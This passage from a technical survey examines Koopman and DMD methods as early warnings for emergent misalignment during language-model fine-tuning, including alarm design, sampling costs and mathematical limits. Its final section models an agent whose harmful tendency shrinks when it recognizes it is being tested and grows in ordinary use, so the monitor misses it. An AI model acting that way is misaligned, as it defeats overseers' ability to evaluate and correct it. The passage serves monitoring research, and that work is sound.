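Whether a change looks sudden also depends on what it is plotted against. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rises smoothly, roughly logarithmically, as the loss on the fine-tuning data falls. But the loss itself can fall within a few steps, so misalignment can still rise abruptly over training time, which is the scale a warning system has to work on.

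### A test for Koopman models

No one appears to have published a Koopman or DMD analysis of a fine-tuning run that produces emergent misalignment. The closest safety application is the classifier by Akrout and colleagues, which sorts finished exchanges rather than tracking a model during training. Researchers could test these methods directly on such a run with existing models and datasets.

The observable would be the distribution of judge scores on a fixed set of questions. At each snapshot, the researcher would sample answers, score them on a continuous scale and record a few quantiles, such as the 5%, 25% and 50%. The lowest quantile matters most, because misalignment first appears in a small share of answers. Separate scores for different behaviours would also help, since Domingues and colleagues found that models that misbehave at nearly the same overall rate can do so in very different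 ways.

The runs should include pairs trained on the same questions, one with harmful answers and the other with harmless ones. Anyone who has seen the data can tell which run in a pair will go wrong, just as weight decay revealed the outcome of most of the grokking runs, so the test also needs groups of runs that differ only in their random seed, where some become misaligned and others don't. Schreiber and Goldstein found three models that became misaligned with one seed but not the other, and mixtures of good and bad data might produce more such cases. The safe runs must also last long enough for late misalignment to appear. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a constraint prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

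An alarm rule could fit Hankel-DMD to the latest 20 snapshots, forecast the next one, and raise an alarm if the forecast error exceeds a limit twice in a row. The researcher would set the limit on separate safe runs so that at most 5% of them trigger an alarm, and then keep it fixed. An alarm would count as correct only if the misalignment rate passes 6% within the next 50 steps.

The Koopman alarm would have to beat these simpler signals at the same false-positive rate:

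- the step number alone, since similar runs may change at similar times
- the current misalignment rate with a lower threshold, such as 2%
- the training loss and the gradient norm
- a straight-line forecast of the same quantiles
- the activation monitor of Nghiem and colleagues

### How often to measure

A 400-step run saved every 10 steps gives 40 snapshots and 21 sliding windows of 20 snapshots each. Neighbouring windows share 19 snapshots, and the run has room for only two windows that don't overlap. A change lasting 30 steps covers about three snapshots. If it starts just after step 300, it first shows in the snapshot at step 310, and an alarm that needs two large errors in a row can't go off before step 320, when two-thirds of the change is over. A warning before the change starts would have to come from earlier snapshots.

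The first window is complete only at step 200, too late for every onset described above. More frequent snapshots help, but the cost rises in proportion:

| Steps between snapshots | Snapshots | Windows of 20 | First window complete | Snapshots during a 30-step change | Answers to score, at 72 per snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 21 | Step 200 | 3 | 2,880 |
| 5 | 80 | 61 | Step 100 | 6 | 5,760 |
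| 2 | 200 | 181 | Step 40 | 15 | 14,400 |
| 1 | 400 | 381 | Step 20 | 30 | 28,800 |

Even with a snapshot at every step, the first window would come too late for Park and colleagues' medical runs. A lower learning rate could spread the change over more steps, but it might also prevent the change. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared.

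Short windows also limit how large the model's vectors can be. Stacking 19 quantiles over four snapshots gives vectors of 76 numbers, but a window of 20 snapshots contains only 16 pairs of successive vectors. With so few pairs, a linear fit would almost always be exact, so its error would be uninformative. Stacking three quantiles over two snapshots gives 18 pairs of six-number vectors, enough for the error to be meaningful. The eigenvalues would still be very uncertain. By the earlier formula, an estimate of 0.9 from 20 snapshots is typically off by about 0.1, so it can't be distinguished from 1.

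Seventy-two answers per snapshot are too few to show exactly when the change happens. Four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous. At a true rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 564 answers per snapshot, or 225,600 for a run measured at every step. Confirming a false-positive rate below 5% again requires at least 59 safe runs. Adding 59 misaligned runs would bring the total to about 27 million answers, and a judge would have to score each one.

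Researchers can reduce this work by saving the small LoRA adapter at every step and scoring many answers only around the change, once they know where it is. A live alarm can't do this because it has to detect the change as it happens. It could instead track the log-probabilities of harmful and harmless answers written in advance, which requires neither sampling nor a judge. This measurement could show a rise in the probability of harmful answers from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, whereas 72 sampled answers would have a 93% chance of containing no harmful answer even at the higher rate. But the prewritten answers may differ from the ones the model would actually give, so researchers would first have to check that the probabilities of both change together.

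## What the cases share and where linear models fail

Nobody has yet run such a test on fine-tuning, so the evidence on Koopman warnings comes from other systems. The main studies differ in what they fit, and even in what counts as a step of time:

| Study | System | One step of time | Observables | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogra and Redman | Small networks in training | Optimizer step | Weights, grouped by node | Forecast of later weights |
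| Redman and colleagues | Transformers that do or don't grok | Optimizer step | Combinations of weights, with delays | Eigenvalues outside the unit circle |
| Wang and colleagues | Transformers learning modular addition | Two optimizer steps | Quantiles of log-probabilities | Residual |
| Kim and colleagues | Untrained transformers | Layer | Residual-stream vectors | Share of eigenvalues with size near 1 |
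| Redman | Agents in CartPole | Environment step | Recent states, with actions as inputs | Largest eigenvalue and controllability rank |
| Akrout and colleagues | Exchanges with language models | Token | Token vectors and functions of them | Errors of matrices fitted to safe and unsafe text |
| Khan and Dey | Simulated debates | Round | Agents' opinions | Slowest-decaying eigenvalue |

They also differ in how well they test the signal:

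| Study | Size of the test | Lead time | Simpler signal compared | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogra and Redman | 25 starts in each of four setups | Up to 15,000 steps | No change | Yes, for later steps of the same run |
| Redman and colleagues | 40 starts | None reported | Training loss | No, they compared groups with known outcomes |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 runs | Median 1,068 steps | Weight norm | Partly: fixed threshold, unstated baseline formula |
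| Kim and colleagues | 214 runs | The whole run | Gradient norm, loss spikes | The score was, but it came with no tested alarm threshold |
| Redman | 25 agents | Not measured | Median reward | Yes, for the group average |
| Akrout and colleagues | Up to 12,000 exchanges | None | Fine-tuned safety classifiers | No, the responses were complete |
| Khan and Dey | 60 new debates | Deadline of 24 rounds | Exponential curve | Yes |

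An eigenvalue of 1.1 means growth during training in one study and growth from layer to layer in another. Kayal and Dashti similarly distinguish between language-model methods that follow a text from token to token and those that follow a single pass through the layers.

Most of the signals in the table, including weight forecasts, eigenvalues and debate deadlines, are meaningless if the linear model fits poorly. Wang and colleagues' residual is still useful in that case because it rises when the model fails. They combine the residual with the eigenvalues in what they call a validity gate. An analyst can interpret the eigenvalues when the residual is low, but if the residual is high, the eigenvalues are unreliable and the residual itself is the signal.

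This rule makes eigenvalues least useful during an abrupt change, when the residual is most likely to be high. Eigenvalue drift before the change, while the fit was still good, could serve as a warning, but none of these studies tested whether such drift occurs.

The clearest forecasts are for systems that settle smoothly, such as models late in training and debates that reach agreement. The evidence on abrupt change is weaker. Wang and colleagues' alarm never fired on an earlier set of random seeds. In Kim and colleagues' main test, checking for missing normalization was enough on its own to identify every run that diverged, with only three false alarms. Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even with larger experiments.

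### Several resting states

Take a network with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4. The slope is w³ − w, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 follows

w′ = 1.1w − 0.1w³.

A weight at −1, 0 or 1 stays there. Near 0, each step multiplies the weight by about 1.1, so 0 is unstable. Near 1 or −1, each step multiplies the weight's distance from that point by about 0.8, so both points are stable.

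Suppose a run starts at w = 0.01 and an analyst fits a linear model to the first few steps. The model forecasts 0.174 for step 30, close to the true value of 0.172. For step 60 it forecasts 3.04, but the weight has levelled off at 0.96. The early data contain almost no information about where the growth will stop.

Adding observables cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose a finite list of continuous observables G(w) follows a linear rule exactly and takes different values for different w. From any start between 0 and 1, the weight w settles at 1, so the observables settle at G(1). When G(w) is split into modes, it therefore has no growing modes or permanent oscillations. The decaying modes shrink to zero, which leaves only the constant part. Since that part does not change during the run, it must equal G(1) from the beginning.

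That holds for every start between 0 and 1, so by continuity the constant part at 0 also equals G(1). Nothing moves at w = 0, so G(0) equals its constant part, and therefore G(0) = G(1). The same argument from the negative side gives G(0) = G(−1). The observables have the same values at three different states, which contradicts the assumption.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove a general version for continuous time. Suppose every trajectory in a connected region stays bounded, and the system has more than one but at most countably many long-run patterns, which can be resting states, repeating cycles or chaotic attractors. Continuous observables that follow a finite linear rule must then merge all the patterns. Liu and colleagues also cite a smooth system, built by Arathoon and Kvalheim, that has two resting states and an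 exact linear model. This is possible because some of its trajectories are unbounded.

The theorem's argument can still apply when minima form continuous valleys instead of separate points, as they often do in large networks. Suppose the example has a second weight v that doesn't affect the loss. Every value of v then has its own resting states, so there are uncountably many and the theorem no longer covers the whole plane. But a run that starts with v = 0 keeps v = 0, and the argument above still holds for those runs.

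One solution is to allow discontinuous observables. In continuous time, w⁻² − 1 is multiplied by e^(−2t) over a time t in every run that doesn't start at 0. Together with the sign of w, which never changes during a run, it describes these runs exactly. However, knowing the sign means already knowing which minimum the run will reach, and in a real network that is often what the analyst wants to predict.

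Another option is to fit a separate local model around each resting state, as Williams and colleagues suggested. This requires data from each region and a way to tell which region the current run is in. Models fitted only to healthy runs will not describe a failed state that nobody has recorded.

A third option is to use an approximate model, since the theorem covers only exact ones. A continuous observable can change steeply near w = 0 and so distinguish the two minima with only a small average error. But that error is concentrated near the boundary, where a small push can change the outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data at short enough intervals, any continuous observables that distinguish two patterns will eventually fail to fit perfectly. This also affects learned dictionaries, because neural networks usually compute continuous functions. *Learning Bounded Koopman Observables*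 (Bakker, Ramachandran and Rosenthal, 2020) analyses related limits on the eigenfunctions that machine learning can find.

### False eigenvalues from a finite dictionary

A finite dictionary can produce eigenvalues that the system does not have. In one example, each step doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, and the dictionary is cos(2πx), cos(4πx) and cos(8πx). One step turns cos(2πx) into cos(4πx), and cos(4πx) into cos(8πx). But cos(8πx) becomes cos(16πx), which is not in the dictionary. Averaged over all x, cos(16πx) is uncorrelated with every function in the dictionary, so the best linear prediction of it is zero.

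Each of these observables keeps an average squared value of ½ forever, but the fitted matrix has three eigenvalues, all equal to 0, which wrongly implies that every combination of the observables vanishes within three steps. A dictionary of 100 such functions would have 100 false eigenvalues. False eigenvalues that persist as the dictionary grows are called spectral pollution. This system is chaotic and has no eigenfunctions except constants. Mezić and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the operator's continuous spectrum.

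Residual DMD, developed by Matthew Colbrook and others, tests each eigenvalue separately. For pairs of successive states x_i and y_i, a proposed eigenvalue λ and its observable g, it computes

√( Σ|g(y_i) − λg(x_i)|² / Σ|g(x_i)|² ).

A true eigenfunction scores 0. In the example, λ = 0 and g = cos(8πx) score 1, so the error is as large as the observable. The original fit doesn't detect this error because it includes only the part of the next value that the dictionary can express. The check uses the same snapshots as the fit.

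*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) shows the check's practical value on monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice. Many of the eigenvalues that extended DMD produced were false, but 17 others had small errors. One of the 17 belonged to a slow decline, with a decay time of 233 months, that earlier DMD work on the Arctic had missed. Forecasts built from checked modes classified ice and open water more accurately than a leading deep-learning model and a leading physical model at lead times of two to six months.

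The residual limits how far ahead a model can forecast. If the operator doesn't increase the norm of observables, the error of an approximate eigenfunction after n steps is at most about n times its one-step residual. At a residual of 0.1, the cutoff Kim and colleagues use, the bound is as large as the observable itself after ten steps.

The residual check fails if there are more observables than snapshots, because the fit is then almost always exact and every eigenvalue, true or not, has a residual of zero. An analyst then has to compute the residuals on new snapshots or use far fewer observables.

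Even with unlimited snapshots, no algorithm can find the correct spectrum for every system in some classes. Colbrook and colleagues prove this for smooth invertible rules on an interval and for continuous, invertible, area-preserving rules on a disk. Any algorithm that uses randomness has at most a 50% chance of success on some of these systems. The proofs construct systems that agree with the data seen so far but behave differently elsewhere, so the 50% limit describes the worst case, not how often ordinary fits fail.

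The obstacle disappears if the system preserves volume and the analyst knows a limit on how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. An algorithm from Colbrook and colleagues then converges and gives error bounds. Training that settles into a minimum does not preserve volume. Colbrook and colleagues can drop that requirement for many such systems, but the analyst still needs to know how smooth the rule that updates the state is. For continuous systems in general, guaranteed convergence takes three limits in order, which no finite training run provides: unlimited data, then an unlimited dictionary, then a residual tolerance that shrinks to zero.

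In practice, a residual check is more useful for confirming a mode than for ruling one out. A small residual on new data supports the eigenvalue. But a growing mode may exist even if none is found, because the dictionary may lack the observable that would reveal it.

Accurate one-step predictions don't guarantee accurate eigenvalues. In *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability*, Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara (2026) trained neural networks to produce dictionaries for six chaotic systems. They trained one version to minimize the one-step prediction error and another to minimize the residuals of the eigenvalues. The version trained on residuals had the lower median error in repeated forecasts for every system and dictionary size. Its median error fell with every increase in dictionary size for four systems, while the other version's did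 so for one.

With the largest dictionaries, the version trained on one-step error placed some eigenvalues where residuals were high, while the other version's eigenvalues were concentrated where residuals were low. Sakata and colleagues regard this as consistent with their hypothesis that reliable eigenvalues improve long forecasts. Changing the training objective could also have improved the forecasts in other ways. The experiments did not include AI systems.

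### Temporary growth

A system can amplify a disturbance greatly even if all its eigenvalues are correct and well inside the unit circle. Consider

x′ = 0.9x + 10y  
y′ = 0.9y.

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. Starting from (0, 1), the state after n steps is (10n × 0.9^(n−1), 0.9^n). It is about 10 times its original size after one step and 39 times after ten. It does not fall below its original size until step 63.

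This happens because y keeps adding to x while both decay. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not at right angles are called non-normal, and only such matrices can temporarily amplify disturbances when every eigenvalue is inside the unit circle. The matrix here is an extreme case because it has only one eigenvector direction.

An alarm based on eigenvalues would not fire, but the growth could still end a run. Kim and colleagues count a single step with a large enough gradient norm as divergence, even if the norm would have fallen again later.

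The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix are also hard to estimate. If the fit returns 0.001 instead of 0 for the effect of x on the next y, the eigenvalues become 0.8 and 1. An error of 0.004 moves them to 0.7 and 1.1. Errors this small can therefore trigger a false alarm or hide a real instability.

Kim and colleagues discuss a measure of this risk, the Kreiss constant. It is the largest value of

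(|z| − 1) × ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

over all complex numbers z outside the unit circle, where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. For a d-by-d matrix whose powers stay bounded, the largest amplification lies between this constant and e × d times the constant. The constant is about 25 in the example, which gives a range from 25 to 136. The true value is 39.

The paper reports no AUROC for the Kreiss constant. A related measure, the eigenvector condition number, predicted divergence with an AUROC of 0.687. The paper describes networks without normalization as having low non-normality and cites a condition number of 1.11, but its results table lists 1.11 as the size of the largest eigenvalue, so it is unclear how much temporary growth those networks allow.

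A more direct remedy is to compute powers of the fitted matrix and measure how much each one can stretch a vector. Unlike the eigenvalues, this amount depends on the units. If u = 100y replaces y in the example, the rule for x becomes x′ = 0.9x + 0.1u, and the large growth disappears. Whitening changes the units in the same way. An analyst therefore has to choose a scale that reflects harm, for example by measuring how much each disturbance raises the loss.

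### Rules that change

A Koopman eigenvalue describes a fixed rule, but learning rates, training data and an agent's tools all change. The usual response is to fit the model to a short window, which creates a trade-off. If an eigenvalue φ rises by r per step, an estimate from n steps has a sampling error of about √((1 − φ²)/n) and lags behind the present value by about rn/2. The combined error is smallest when

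n = (2(1 − φ²)/r²)^(1/3).

For a single variable with φ near 0.9, this gives:

| Steps for φ to rise from 0.9 to 1 | Best window, in steps | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,560 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 336 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 72 | 0.063 |

In the fastest case, even the best window has a typical error of nearly two-thirds of the whole rise.

Wang and colleagues tried windows of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps on a subset of their grokking runs. With a weight decay of 1, the average peak residual hardly changed, at 0.664, 0.676 and 0.672. The peak came 675 to 987 steps after test accuracy reached 99%, so even with shorter windows it was too late to serve as a warning. Their alarm also needs 1,000 steps of data at the standard window length.

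Short windows can also hide an instability that arises from the changes themselves. Suppose a system alternates between two rules:

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.5x + 2y | 0.5y |
| Rule B | 0.5x | 2x + 0.5y |

Both rules have eigenvalues of 0.5, so a run that followed only one of them would settle. When the rules alternate, the system grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. For the same reason, the eigenvalues that Kim and colleagues compute for separate layers do not determine how the whole stack behaves.

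Analysts can forecast better when they know how the rule will change. For the quadratic loss ½hθ², gradient descent follows θ′ = θ − h(ηθ). If the learning rate η rises from 0.05 to 0.1 during the recorded steps, a linear fit with θ and ηθ as observables recovers h. With h = 10, the analyst can then calculate that training will become unstable at η = 0.2, before the schedule reaches that value. DMD with control would miss this if it treated η as an added input, because η multiplies the weight. The tutorial by Mezić and colleagues covers such models, which are called bilinear. In real networks, h also changes, and Cohen and colleagues found that it adjusts to the learning rate, so the forecast would need frequent updates.

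A new dataset or tool can change the rule in a single step. Earlier windows then contain no information about the new rule unless a similar change has happened before. The analyst can restart the window at the switch, but the alarm has to stay off until the window fills again. If the switch itself causes the failure, the warning comes too late.

### Data that miss the behaviour of interest

A fit can pass every check on the available data and still be wrong about deployment. Suppose z measures some harmful tendency of an agent, and c is 1 when the agent recognizes that it is being tested and 0 otherwise. Let

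z′ = 0.8z + 0.3(1 − c)z.

z shrinks by a fifth per step in recognized tests and grows by a tenth per step in ordinary use. If the agent recognizes every test, c is always 1 in the data, so (1 − c)z is always zero. DMD then finds the eigenvalue 0.8 with zero residual, even on tests the analyst held out. Adding c to the dictionary doesn't help, because any coefficient on (1 − c)z fits the data equally well.

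A few unrecognized tests are not enough by themselves. If they make up 1% of the data and z is equally large in both groups, the pooled fit gives an eigenvalue of 0.803. The analyst would have to measure c, or at least suspect that it matters, and fit the two groups separately. In a language-model loop, the embedding may omit the text that reveals the test.

Rare behaviour causes a similar problem even when the agent cannot recognize tests. If a harmful pattern starts in one conversation in 1,000, then 1,000 independent test conversations have a 37% chance of containing no example. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 conversations, and a single example would still not be enough to fit the pattern's dynamics. Searching for inputs that trigger the pattern is more efficient than random sampling, but it requires some idea of what to look for.

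The convergence guarantees of Colbrook and colleagues do not remove this problem, because they assume that the analyst observes the full state, which developers seldom record for an agent. Colbrook and colleagues leave partial measurements to future work.

One remedy is to keep using the fitted model after deployment. In the example, the first unrecognized step would produce an error of 0.3z, so a residual alarm could detect the difference at once. A limited trial on real tasks could provide this data before a full release, if the agent behaves the same way in the trial as it would afterwards.
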